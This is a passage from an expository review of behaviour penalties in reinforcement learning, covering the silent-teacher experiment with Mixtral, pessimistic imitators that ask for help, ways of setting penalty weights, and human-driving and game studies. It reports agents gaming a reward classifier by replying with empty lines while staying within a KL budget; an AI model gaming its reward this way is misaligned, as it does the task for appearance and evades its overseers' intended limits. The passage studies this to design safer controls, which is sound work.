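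Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty weight per token, as is usual for language models, but couldn't find one that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a weight large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. So they built a hard limit into the policy. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining KL budget to use, and the policy blended the network's output with Mixtral's predictions to use that amount. The total budget rose from zero to either 10 or 20 nats during training. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

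The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher sent an empty line, the student replied with one, and the classifier rated the exchange as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. Rewards added up over the episode, so many short exchanges could earn more than a few long ones. Most of the KL divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because Mixtral began to predict silence after a few empty replies. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. The 10-nat agents couldn't make that change within their KL budget and fell silent less reliably.

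Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on longer episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average allowance per token. The share of empty replies still stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long conversation is normal.

Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised transcript.

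| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents over 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points. The judge was a fairly weak model by later standards, but it is easy to see that a teacher who ignores a student is worse than one who answers.

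Showing that Mixtral misjudged its demonstrators is harder, because nobody can measure the agent's divergence from the people who wrote the training data. Cohen and colleagues instead argue from plausibility. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain, and they doubt that even one recorded conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is more than 10 nats from the real demonstrators. That follows if the agent almost always falls silent. If it did so in only half of its conversations, the same rarity would guarantee only that the divergence was at least 4.3 nats. Mixtral also learned from text of every kind, which may include badly formatted transcripts with missing lines. If so, part of the probability it gives to silence could be accurate for web text, though still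 inaccurate for teachers.

The experiment does not test one of the four claims, that nearly optimal policies are simple because they are optimal. Silence is simple whether or not it is optimal, and it happened to score well under this reward function. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that their results would look the same if the claim were false in practice. They did observe an agent steering a predictive model into a simple pattern and then staying there with little penalty.

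### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy replaces the Bayesian imitator with a *pessimistic* one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed for imitation without reward in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The idea of preparing for the worst case among plausible models goes back to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which applied it to models of the world rather than of a person.

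The pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the 2021 paper, describes this as asking for help when plausible models disagree about probabilities.

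Suppose there are three models of what the technician does in a certain state.

| | Weight | Lowers the gain | Raises the gain | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 10% | – |
| Model B | 30% | 80% | 20% | – |
| Model C | 10% | 100% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | – | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Pessimist with α = 0.2 | – | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Pessimist with α = 0.05 | – | 80% | 0% | 20% |

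If model C is right, the technician never raises the gain here. Under the Bayesian average, an agent that raises it every time has a divergence of only 2.1 nats. With α at 0.05, the pessimist keeps model C, and any policy that ever raises the gain has an infinite divergence. With α at 0.2, the pessimist drops model C, so this protection is lost.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's divergence from the demonstrator is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues state this as a containment theorem, in which every policy within a budget b of the pessimistic imitator is also within b of the demonstrator. This provides the guarantee that the triangle inequality could not, but it is no stronger than the guarantee from an exact model, so the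 earlier limits on rare events still apply.

The true model remains among the models kept at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million, 99% confidence requires an α of at most one in a hundred million. Engineers would have to guess w because they wouldn't know which model is true. The guarantee also requires the true model to be on the initial list, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this will often be infeasible for real demonstrators.

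### What the caution costs

An agent trained under this penalty must be able to decline to act. In the last row of the table, the probabilities of the two actions sum to 0.8, so an agent that always acts diverges by at least 0.22 nats at every step and exceeds a 1-nat budget on the fifth. If it asks for help 20% of the time, it can match the pessimist with no divergence.

How often it would have to ask is uncertain. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking, cubed and added up over all time, has a finite expected total. The requests therefore become rarer, although they may never stop. The total is at most

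A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions. The cube makes this bound enormous. In their own toy example, an assistant learns which restaurants to recommend to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It has about half a million models of the human travel agent, 17 possible actions and an α of 10^(−14). If all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10^50. In practice, the assistant asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever left. Only three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it needed help with about 4% of them. This is encouraging for the method, but the true travel agent was always one of the models, which is the assumption most likely to fail outside a toy.

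The main obstacle is computation, because the method has to track the weights of a huge number of models and run all the plausible ones at every step. Finding a tractable approximation is an open question, according to Cohen and colleagues. A small ensemble of networks could stand in for the list of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless someone shows that the ensemble covers every important hypothesis. Their peer-reviewed version, published in July 2025, still describes the pessimistic imitator as a theoretical alternative, and no practical implementation seems to have appeared since.

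### Objections to imitation as a limit

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another defended the plan, arguing that wherever we can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The reply was that rewards can be extrapolated further, since someone can sensibly reward an agent for winning a chess game or curing malaria even if they would never have taken the same steps, and it is hard to see what an uncertain imitator would ask in such a case.

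The reply seems right to me as a criticism of the formal method, because asking for help in that method means the demonstrator picks the next action.

A researcher who doesn't know the next step towards a cure can't supply it when asked. Letting the agent propose a step for people to approve would help more, but the theorems don't cover that. Cohen and colleagues accept that any penalty against radically inhuman behaviour may limit what a superhuman agent can achieve. They aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

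Designers could also leave out reinforcement learning and use the imitator alone. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, and rejects them. On that view, the danger comes from optimising against the imitator's uncertainty. But using the imitator alone loses most of the improvement that reinforcement learning was meant to bring.

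Another LessWrong reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through small changes to a real photograph, and wondered whether applying the penalty at several scales might help. Each empty reply adds little penalty token by token, but a summary such as "the teacher ignored the student throughout" might be very unusual. The reader noted that this would need testing. The probabilities of summaries would also come from a fitted model, whose mistakes the agent could exploit.

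### When the model is too certain

The Bayesian imitator fails by leaving too much probability on things the demonstrator wouldn't do. The networks that engineers actually fit to continuous actions can fail in the opposite way. As described earlier, Rudner and colleagues found that a Gaussian network's predicted spread shrinks almost to zero away from the demonstrations, where it ought to grow. For an agent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a behaviour model with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the KL divergence is

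ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the agent's changes to the gain have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the model has the same mean and spread, the divergence is zero. If the model's spread shrinks to 0.1 points, the divergence is 196.5 nats even though the means are still equal, and the penalty overwhelms the reward.

Keeping the spread above a minimum didn't fix training in experiments by Rudner and colleagues, whose network-based models had a variance floor of about 0.01. A floor keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards bad predictions in unfamiliar states. Only a spread that grows in those states would weaken the pull. Adding an entropy term when fitting the model didn't prevent the spread from collapsing either, and replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

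To isolate the effect of the spread in the door-opening task, they gave several behaviour models the same mean predictions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own, and changed only the spread. Agents trained with spreads from neural networks, including ensembles, reached a success rate of at most 20% and then got worse, while those trained with the spread from a Gaussian process reached nearly 100%. An ensemble may therefore be a poor approximation of the pessimistic imitator, since its networks can all be confident in the same unfamiliar state.

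The Gaussian process takes more computing time. With 1,000 recorded actions from a simulated running robot, a round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 it took 47. On this robot, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen, so small datasets may sometimes be enough.

The growing spread also weakens the penalty, which matters more for safety than for the learning speed Rudner and colleagues wanted to improve. If the spread grows from 2 points to 20, the penalty for shifting the agent's mean by 10 points falls from 12.5 nats to 0.125. This freedom to explore helps a simulated hand learn to open a door, but an agent controlling a real turbine would have the most freedom in the states where the technician's records are least informative.

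## How are the weight and the threshold chosen?

At least one number in a behaviour penalty can't be learned from the records, because they show what the technician did but not how far an agent can safely depart from it. The main procedures for choosing that number differ in what they hold fixed and what engineers need beforehand.

| What stays fixed | What can vary | What engineers need |
|---|---|---|
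| The weight | How far the policy departs from the demonstrator | Trials on the machine, or an accurate simulator |
| The average log-likelihood of the agent's actions | The weight | A target for the average |
| The total KL divergence per episode | When the agent diverges | A budget, and a policy built to keep to it |
| Nothing, since an operator moves the weight | The weight and the behaviour | An operator who notices bad control in time |

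### Trial and error

Researchers usually train policies at several weights and keep the weight that performs best. For SPOT, Wu and colleagues considered up to six weights per dataset, from 0.05 to 2 for the walking robots and from 0.025 to 1 for the mazes. They tuned the weight with three training runs, then trained ten new policies at the best weight for the published scores. Testing six weights on a single maze with three runs each requires eighteen policies and, at 100 test episodes per policy, 1,800 attempts at the maze.

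Testing all eighteen policies is easy in a simulator. On a real turbine, some of them would have too weak a penalty, and the engineers would find out by watching them run the machine badly. Wu and colleagues defend the method for fields like robotics, where a team can test a limited number of policies on real equipment. They also list it as a limitation, because extensive testing is impractical in most real applications. The limitation matters more when the penalty is there for safety, since much of its purpose is to avoid running the machine badly.

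Engineers can at least measure how strictly a weight constrains the agent without running any trials. To compare SPOT with five other methods, Wu and colleagues took each policy and calculated the log-likelihood that 95% of its actions exceed in the recorded states. SPOT generally scored highest among equally strict policies. Before running any policy on the machine, engineers could use the same calculation to rule out weights that let the agent stray too far.

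It wouldn't show which of the remaining policies performs best. That is hard to judge from records because, as Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) explain in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, if engineers had a more accurate way to evaluate a policy than the one used in training, they should have trained with it. The problem may be milder for behaviour penalties. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that policies kept close to the records are easier to rank offline.

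### Adjusting the weight during training

As described earlier, ACPO, the method by Han and colleagues, raises the weight when the average log-likelihood is below a target and lowers it when the average is above. After each training step it applies the rule

new λ = max(0, λ − η × (average log-likelihood − target))

where η is a small step size.

In the example with four actions, an agent with an entropy weight α of 2 and a penalty weight of 2 chooses the reward hack D 40.2% of the time, and its average log-likelihood is −2.52. If the target is −2 and η is 0.5, one step changes the penalty weight to 2 − 0.5 × (−2.52 + 2), or 2.26. This raises the average to −2.11 and lowers D's probability to 29.8%. Further steps bring the weight to 2.34, where the average meets the target and D's probability is 27%.

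The rule moves the weight in the right direction because, as Han and colleagues proved, a higher weight never lowers the average. The average rises at a rate equal to the log-likelihood's variance divided by α. At a weight of 2 the variance is 3.21, so the average should rise by about 1.61 per unit of weight. The step of 0.26 should raise it by 0.42, close to the actual 0.40. The proof assumes that the value estimates stay fixed and that the agent follows the exact best policy, but in training the estimates keep changing and a neural network only approximates that policy. Han and colleagues use a far smaller step size, 0.00001. If the average were 3 nats below the target, the weight would need about 3,300 steps to rise from its initial 0.1 to 0.2.

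ACPO had the highest total on NeoRL2 and was the best method on four of the seven datasets. Its clearest lead was on a blood-glucose task, where it scored 94.9 and plain imitation scored 75.1. On SafetyHalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, it scored 67.1, below both imitation (70.2) and the records (73.6). That gap is about one standard deviation over three runs, so it could be due to chance.

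During training, the weight typically rose at first and then gradually declined. Han and colleagues think this happens because early value estimates are poor and lead the agent towards unfamiliar actions, so the rule increases the penalty until the estimates improve. However, the rule doesn't measure the quality of the estimates. Slow adjustment alone would also produce a rise and fall, because the weight keeps rising until the average reaches the target and may by then be higher than necessary.

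Someone still has to choose the target. Han and colleagues set it separately for each group of tasks, at values from −0.2 to −10, and don't explain how they chose these values. The typical likelihoods at the two extremes differ by a factor of about 18,000. If the values came from tests in the simulator, then the method still relies on trial and error, now to set the target instead of the weight. The choice of target has a large effect in the four-action example, again with α at 2.

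| Target for the average log-likelihood | Weight that meets it | Probability of the reward hack D |
|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 3.69 | 3% |
| −2 | 2.34 | 27% |
| −3 | 1.70 | 53% |

The first target is the demonstrator's own average. It is a sensible starting point because engineers can calculate it from the records without a trial, although the agent still chooses D three times as often as the demonstrator does. No agent can meet a target above −0.51 here, because always taking the most common action gives an average of −0.51. With such a target, the rule would raise the weight forever.

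### Building a budget into the policy

In the silent-teacher experiment, Cohen and colleagues used a KL budget for the whole episode because they couldn't find a fixed penalty per token that worked. As an invented example of how every fixed weight can fail, suppose a modest improvement in the teacher's replies earns 0.5 more reward per episode and diverges from Mixtral by 2 nats, while silence earns 10 more and diverges by 10 nats. The improvement is worthwhile only at weights below 0.25, but silence is worthwhile at any weight below 1, so any weight high enough to prevent silence also prevents the improvement.

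A budget limits the divergence regardless of the reward. At the start of training, the network uses one sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token. A search finds the blend of the network's preferred distribution and Mixtral's prediction whose KL divergence equals that amount.

With a budget of 10 nats, the first token can use 0.625. Suppose Mixtral gives an empty line a probability of 1% and the network gives it 100%. The blend is then about one quarter network and three quarters Mixtral, which raises the probability to 26%. The deduction from the budget is the logarithm of the ratio between the drawn token's probability under the blend and its probability under Mixtral. An empty line therefore uses 3.25 nats and leaves 6.75, while any other token adds 0.29 nats to the budget. On average, the deduction is the intended 0.625.

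A single episode can exceed the budget because the design limits an average at each step. If Mixtral gave the preferred token a probability of one in a million, the agent could raise it to about 6% with the same 0.625 nats. If the agent then drew this token, it would use 11 nats at once, more than the entire budget.

Cohen and colleagues raised the budget from zero in equal increments over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps, so the agent began as a copy of Mixtral and could gradually depart further from it. They chose the final budgets of 10 and 20 nats by hand. A budget is easier to interpret than a weight because it implies a maximum probability for a rare event, at least if the behaviour model is accurate. But it doesn't control how the agent departs from the behaviour model, so the agents could still fall silent.

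### A setting that the operator can move

Swazinna and colleagues leave the choice of weight until after training. Their method, LION, trains one policy that takes the weight as an input along with the machine's state. As in the navigation grid described earlier, λ multiplies the reward and 1 − λ multiplies the penalty, here a squared distance, so the policy ranges from pure imitation at λ = 0 to no penalty at λ = 1. Training draws λ at random so that the policy learns the whole range. About 64% of the draws fall within 0.01 of 0 or 1, because Swazinna and colleagues found that the extremes need more training than the values between them.

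Even at λ = 0, where the policy is meant to imitate the recorded behaviour, simulated runs drifted into states that the records don't contain, and the policy diverged from the real demonstrations. Swazinna and colleagues therefore added a penalty, applied when λ is zero, for departing from the recorded actions.

The operator can adjust λ without retraining. They start the machine at λ = 0 and check that the policy behaves like the familiar controller. They then raise λ in small steps, and go back to the last satisfactory value if performance worsens or the behaviour becomes uncomfortable.

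Swazinna and colleagues demonstrated LION in the navigation grid that Najib and colleagues later reused, with 1,000 recorded interactions. As λ rose, the policy headed less often for the upper-right destination and more often for the lower-left one, which is closer to the high rewards. Its destination then moved upwards until, at λ = 1, it reached the point with the highest reward. Giving the policy complete freedom worked because the learned model of the grid was accurate, and they warn that a model may be inaccurate when data are scarce or unsuitable. They also tested LION on sixteen Industrial Benchmark datasets, and report that performance mostly changed smoothly with λ. An operator who stops raising λ when results start to worsen should therefore lose little performance.

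The reward's weight relative to the penalty is λ/(1 − λ), so the same increase in λ raises this ratio more when λ is closer to 1. The ratio is 1 at λ = 0.5 and 9 at λ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1, where the penalty is removed altogether.

Raising λ is still a trial on the real machine. It is gentler than testing SPOT's weights because it starts from known behaviour and a person can reverse it immediately. But the operator can react only to problems that show up. If a higher λ raises the daily chance of a breakdown from 0.1% to 1%, there is still a 74% chance that the operator sees no breakdown in the first 30 days. The operator would probably take the lack of breakdowns as a reason to raise λ again.

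### Loosening the penalty over time

When SPOT's agents continued learning in the mazes, Wu and colleagues reduced the weight steadily for 800,000 steps and then held it at a fifth of its initial value. They did not reduce it further because errors in the value estimates remained serious even with new experience. With an initial weight of 0.5, the penalty for the technician's maximum increase in the gain would be about 12 times the average value at the start and 2.4 times at the end.

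The weight decreases on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent has learned anything. This worked well in the mazes, where a failed attempt does no damage. For a turbine, it would be safer to reduce the weight only when evidence from the machine supports it.

The behaviour model stayed fixed throughout, because earlier work had found such models hard to update online. SPOT's agent is therefore still compared with the demonstrator, but it gets more freedom to depart from the demonstrator's behaviour.

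Najib and colleagues' penalty compares each round's policies with records that include runs from earlier rounds, so the standard changes from round to round. Each round adds 2,000 steps to the records. If the technician's original records cover 1,000 steps, as the initial data did in the researchers' hard-limit experiment, two thirds of the data come from learned policies after one round and 86% after three.

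They expect this to weaken the penalty. When the policies vary, the recorded actions spread out, so the model accepts a wider range and the safety criterion has less effect with each round. They suggest this may explain why the diversity term helped less with the soft constraint than with the hard one, but they didn't measure how much the accepted range grew.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. It assumes that the technician's changes to the gain average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the threshold is 0.5. In every round, the new policies go exactly to the edge of the permitted range, and engineers then refit the Gaussian to all the data. The table gives the changes to the gain, in points, that incur no penalty.

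| Rounds completed | Half the policies raise the gain, half lower it | All the policies raise the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.4 to 2.4 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| 1 | −2.6 to 2.6 | −0.3 to 3.5 |
| 2 | −2.8 to 2.8 | 0.5 to 4.1 |
| 3 | −3.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 to 4.7 |

The range widens slowly when the policies vary, but moves much faster when they all push in the same direction. After two rounds of this, the penalty applies to leaving the gain alone, which was originally the technician's most typical choice, even though every policy stayed within the range that applied when it ran.

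### Who should approve a wider range?

Whether to refit the model on records of an earlier agent's actions depends on whether the penalty is meant to avoid unknown consequences or harm. Refitting is reasonable if the aim is to avoid unknown consequences, because the new records show what the new actions did. It is harder to justify if the aim is to avoid harm, because an action doesn't become acceptable just because an earlier agent took it often.

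Engineers could separate the two aims by using all the data to update their model of the machine, but adding only records that a responsible person has reviewed to the behaviour model. They could also keep the original behaviour model and score every new policy against it. In the last row of the table, a raise of 4.7 points scores 0.5 under the refitted model, which is the limit of what that model permits. The same raise scores 0.07 under the original model, which would alert a reviewer to how far the standard has moved.

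Swazinna and colleagues give control to the person who would otherwise run the machine, and they expect that regulation may one day require this kind of human control. The operator knows the machine and can react at once, so they are well suited to moving λ within agreed limits. They are less suited to approving a new standard of comparison, because a gradual change can come to seem normal to someone who watches it every day, and some damage, such as fatigue, builds up slowly. An engineer who is responsible for the turbine's condition and can compare months of wear data would be better suited to that decision.

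Hard limits like those Najib and colleagues built into the controller could be a further safeguard. Those limits are based on professionals' knowledge of the equipment, not on the records, so new data cannot widen them, and a person has to change them deliberately.

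## What has been found with models of human drivers and players?

An unusual action on a turbine is dangerous because of what it does to the machine. On a road, an unusual action is also dangerous because other people decide what to do by predicting what each driver will do. If a car stops where nobody normally stops, the driver behind may hit it. Part of the hazard is that the action is unlikely, so a behaviour penalty comes closer to measuring harm on a road than in a factory.

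This matters most in *self-play*, where an agent learns in simulation among copies of itself. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains why self-play suits chess better than driving. A chess program that wins against itself will also be strong against other opponents. Drivers have different destinations but must share conventions, and copies of one agent can settle on conventions that no human follows. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

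Engineers can write the missing conventions into the reward, but this is slow. GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play driving system, needed nine separately tuned reward terms as well as randomised training conditions. A penalty for departing from a model of human driving is meant to replace most of this work.

### Diplomacy and other games

Researchers had already seen this problem in the games Diplomacy and Hanabi. In Diplomacy, seven players move their armies at the same time and often need each other's support to gain ground. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. Self-play agents in both games developed conventions that worked poorly with people. For example, two copies of a Hanabi program could learn to treat a hint about a red card as an instruction to discard the oldest card, which a human partner couldn't know.

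One remedy is KL-regularised search, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues studied in several games in 2022. The program starts with a behaviour model fitted to human games. On each turn it simulates how the game might continue, estimates the value Q of each possible move, and chooses moves with probabilities proportional to

π_β(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty, as in the example with four actions, except that the values come from search. If the penalty's weight is low enough, a highly valued move can again become the most likely choice even if people rarely play it.

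In Diplomacy, the search also has to predict what the other players will do that turn. A program that predicts they will play as it does may rely on support that no person would offer. If it applies the same formula to them, its predictions reflect both their interests and human habits.

According to Cornelisse and colleagues, KL-regularised search produced human-like play in several games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used the human model in both search and learning, for a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. Cornelisse and colleagues say this line of work led to agents that coordinate better with human partners. Testing agents with human partners is more direct than the tests in any of the driving studies below, which use recorded or simulated traffic instead of live human drivers.

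### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to know how much human data a driving agent needs. From the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings, they used only the path of Waymo's own vehicle, which an expert human drove. They fitted separate behaviour models to 67 recordings (about 10 minutes of driving), 200 (about 30 minutes), 1,200 (about 3 hours) and 12,000 (about 30 hours).

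They then froze each model and trained a new agent by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years on the road. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.075 applied in the situations the agent encountered, including ones that were not in the recordings.

In the test, each agent drove in 10,000 new scenes where all the other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. The table also includes SMART, a leading imitation model trained on the full dataset and then further in simulation. A clean trip is one that reaches the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

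| Human driving data | Clean trips | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART, 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made no clear difference to them. But the share of clean trips hardly changed, because the agent left the road more than twice as often. With 10 minutes of data, the agent did worse overall than with none.

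Collisions that weren't the agent's fault also became more common, rising from 0.6% of trips without human data to 2.5% with 10 minutes and 1.3% with 30 minutes. With 30 hours of data, the rate was back to 0.6%. The recorded cars can't brake or swerve, so real drivers would avoid some of these collisions. Others may have happened because the agent was somewhere the recorded drivers had no reason to expect a car, which is the kind of failure the penalty should prevent.

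The at-fault collisions also became less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much each impact changed the agent's speed, a common stand-in for the risk of injury. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, and the share above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. These percentages don't give whole numbers of collisions when applied to the listed totals of 213 and 62 at-fault collisions, so they probably leave some out. The difference is still large, because the 2.0% can only be one collision and the 23.3% represents at least 20.

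The penalty also made the agents drive more like people. Without it they rushed, finishing in 3.8 seconds on average rather than 6.4. With it, their average error relative to the human driver fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6 along the direction of travel, and from 2.4 metres to 1.3 sideways. In videos, the agents with the penalty kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

Surprisingly, such a poor behaviour model was enough. On its own, the model fitted to 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of trips cleanly, while the agent trained with it completed 97% cleanly. The reward evidently corrected many of the model's mistakes, though Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how.

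Part of the explanation may be the direction of the penalty, which is a forward KL and so averages over the human model's actions. If an agent spends 10% of its time on something the model considers impossible and otherwise copies the model, its forward KL is only 0.105 nats, whereas the usual reverse KL would be infinite. At a weight of 0.075, the penalty is 0.008 per step. This leaves the agent free to correct the model but does little to prevent a rare and bizarre manoeuvre, so the collision penalty in the reward has to prevent it.

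The method also takes more from real traffic than the figure of 30 minutes suggests. The road layouts, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. When Cornelisse and colleagues kept the 30-minute model but trained on only 10 scenes, at-fault collisions rose from 0.7% to 14%. Engineers therefore need little data on how people act, provided they have many recorded scenes to train on.

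The advantage over SMART also mostly disappears in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes where the vehicles' paths crossed most often, the penalised agents had at-fault collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of trips, compared with 2.7% for SMART. Cornelisse and colleagues report these figures but write that their lead over the other methods is as large as before. The penalised agents did still have fewer at-fault collisions than self-play without human data, which had a rate of 4.9% with the same 50,000 training scenes.

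### A reference model that sees the whole road

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference model called CAT-K, a version of SMART trained on about 500,000 recordings. The agent receives the log-likelihood of each action under this model as a reward, and a KL penalty for differing from the model. The penalty uses the usual reverse KL.

CAT-K takes in the whole scene and what has happened so far, while the agent takes in only what is within 50 metres at that moment. The agent can therefore learn from a model with more information than it will have on the road. But if CAT-K brakes for something beyond the agent's range, the agent can't distinguish that situation from one where CAT-K would keep going, so it can at best match CAT-K's average behaviour across the two.

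Both models choose from the same list of 200 short movements, each lasting 0.2 seconds, so the KL divergence is an exact sum over the list and the likelihood is an ordinary probability. This avoids the difficulties with densities described earlier. The method didn't need a minimum value for the model's probabilities to keep training stable, unlike an older method that used a simple imitation model and low-level control actions.

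The table compares the method, called SPACeR, with self-play trained on rewards alone, self-play with a KL penalty towards a simple imitation model, and two pure imitation models. Realism is the score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings. Path error is the distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest simulated path. Speed is the number of scenes simulated per second.

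| Method | Realism | Path error | Collisions | Left the road | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, rewards only | 0.710 | 12.7 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 212 |
| Self-play, simple imitation model | 0.716 | 12.3 | 4.4% | 5.3% | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 | 3.6% | 5.6% | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 | 17% | 13% | 22.5 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 | 6% | 9% | 22.5 |

SPACeR made the agent much more human-like, cutting the path error by two thirds, but it didn't make the agent measurably safer than self-play on rewards alone. The collision rates of 3.6% and 3.8% differ by less than their margins of 1.0 and 0.5 percentage points. The *SPACeR* project page gives different figures, apparently from an earlier version, in which collisions rose from 1% to 2% with the penalty.

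The safety advantage over the imitation models is clearer. SPACeR had fewer collisions and left the road less often than its own reference model. It also ran about ten times faster, with a network about one fiftieth the size. This suits its main purpose, providing realistic traffic for testing other driving systems.

Further tests used the reference model for either a log-likelihood reward or a KL penalty, but not both. Adding only the log-likelihood reward lowered realism from 0.70 to 0.69 and increased the path error from 14.4 metres to 21.1. Adding only the KL penalty raised realism to 0.73 and cut the path error to 4.1 metres. The log-likelihood reward made the agent's actions less varied as training went on, as expected from the formulas, because it has no entropy term.

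With the KL penalty in place, Chang and colleagues could also remove the reward for reaching a destination, and the agents behaved no less realistically. That reward encourages agents to accelerate unnaturally, so the human model was a better guide to normal progress than the designers' reward.

Agents got most of the benefit from even a rough reference model of how people drive. A small version with a realism score of 0.636 still produced an agent that scored 0.732. Cornelisse and colleagues likewise found that realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and then stopped improving.

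### When the penalty holds the agent back

Huynh and Nguyen (2024) say in *SoftCTRL* that a KL penalty can make a driving agent too conservative, meaning that it sticks too closely to the imitation model even where the model is wrong, not that it drives timidly. A small steering error can take the car to a position that no recorded driver was in. The model's next action is worse there, and the penalty then pulls the agent towards it.

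To fix this, they add an entropy bonus so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. They add ατ ln π₀(a|s) to the reward, where π₀ is the imitation model, and train with SAC, which already rewards entropy with a weight of τ. They show that this is equivalent to a KL penalty with a weight of ατ plus an entropy bonus with a weight of (1 − α)τ. They use α = 0.4 and τ = 1.2, so the weights are 0.48 and 0.72.

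With these weights, the best policy is proportional to π₀(a|s)^0.4 × exp(Q/1.2). If one action is 100 times as likely as another under the imitation model, it gets only a 6.3-fold advantage, compared with 100-fold under a pure KL penalty. In the framework of Han and colleagues described earlier, this lies between a support constraint and KL.

Huynh and Nguyen also give the imitation model's actions a fixed spread. Because the spread can't shrink in unfamiliar states, they avoid the exploding penalties that Rudner and colleagues found, but it also doesn't widen where data is missing.

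They tested the agents on 100 unseen 25-second scenes recorded on a fixed route in Palo Alto, with the other vehicles' movements replayed from the recordings. A failure is a collision or a departure of at least 4 metres from the human driver's path. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Method | Failures | Collisions | Off the human path | Average distance from the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
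| Imitation alone | 34.0 | 25.3 | 8.7 | 10.6 m |
| SAC alone | 48.3 | 27.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 m |
| SAC with an ordinary KL penalty | 34.7 | 19.3 | 15.3 | 21.0 m |
| SoftCTRL | 28.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 22.6 m |

SoftCTRL had 17% fewer failures and 41% fewer collisions than imitation alone. The KL penalty helped, since SAC without it failed far more often and swerved and braked abruptly. However, setting the KL weight too high increased failures, and training didn't converge when the entropy bonus was zero.

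The comparison with the ordinary KL penalty is less convincing. That version also included entropy, with a weight the algorithm set automatically. Its failures varied by 6.4 between runs, about as much as the difference between its failures and SoftCTRL's. It was also twice as far from the human driver as imitation alone, so it is very unlikely that the penalty kept it too close to the imitation model. The result supports tuning the balance between entropy and KL, but it doesn't show that excessive caution caused the ordinary version's failures.

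The reward also makes the role of the penalty harder to judge. The reward already subtracts 20 for each collision and, at every step, the agent's distance from the recorded driver, so the agent gets information about human behaviour from both the reward and the penalty.

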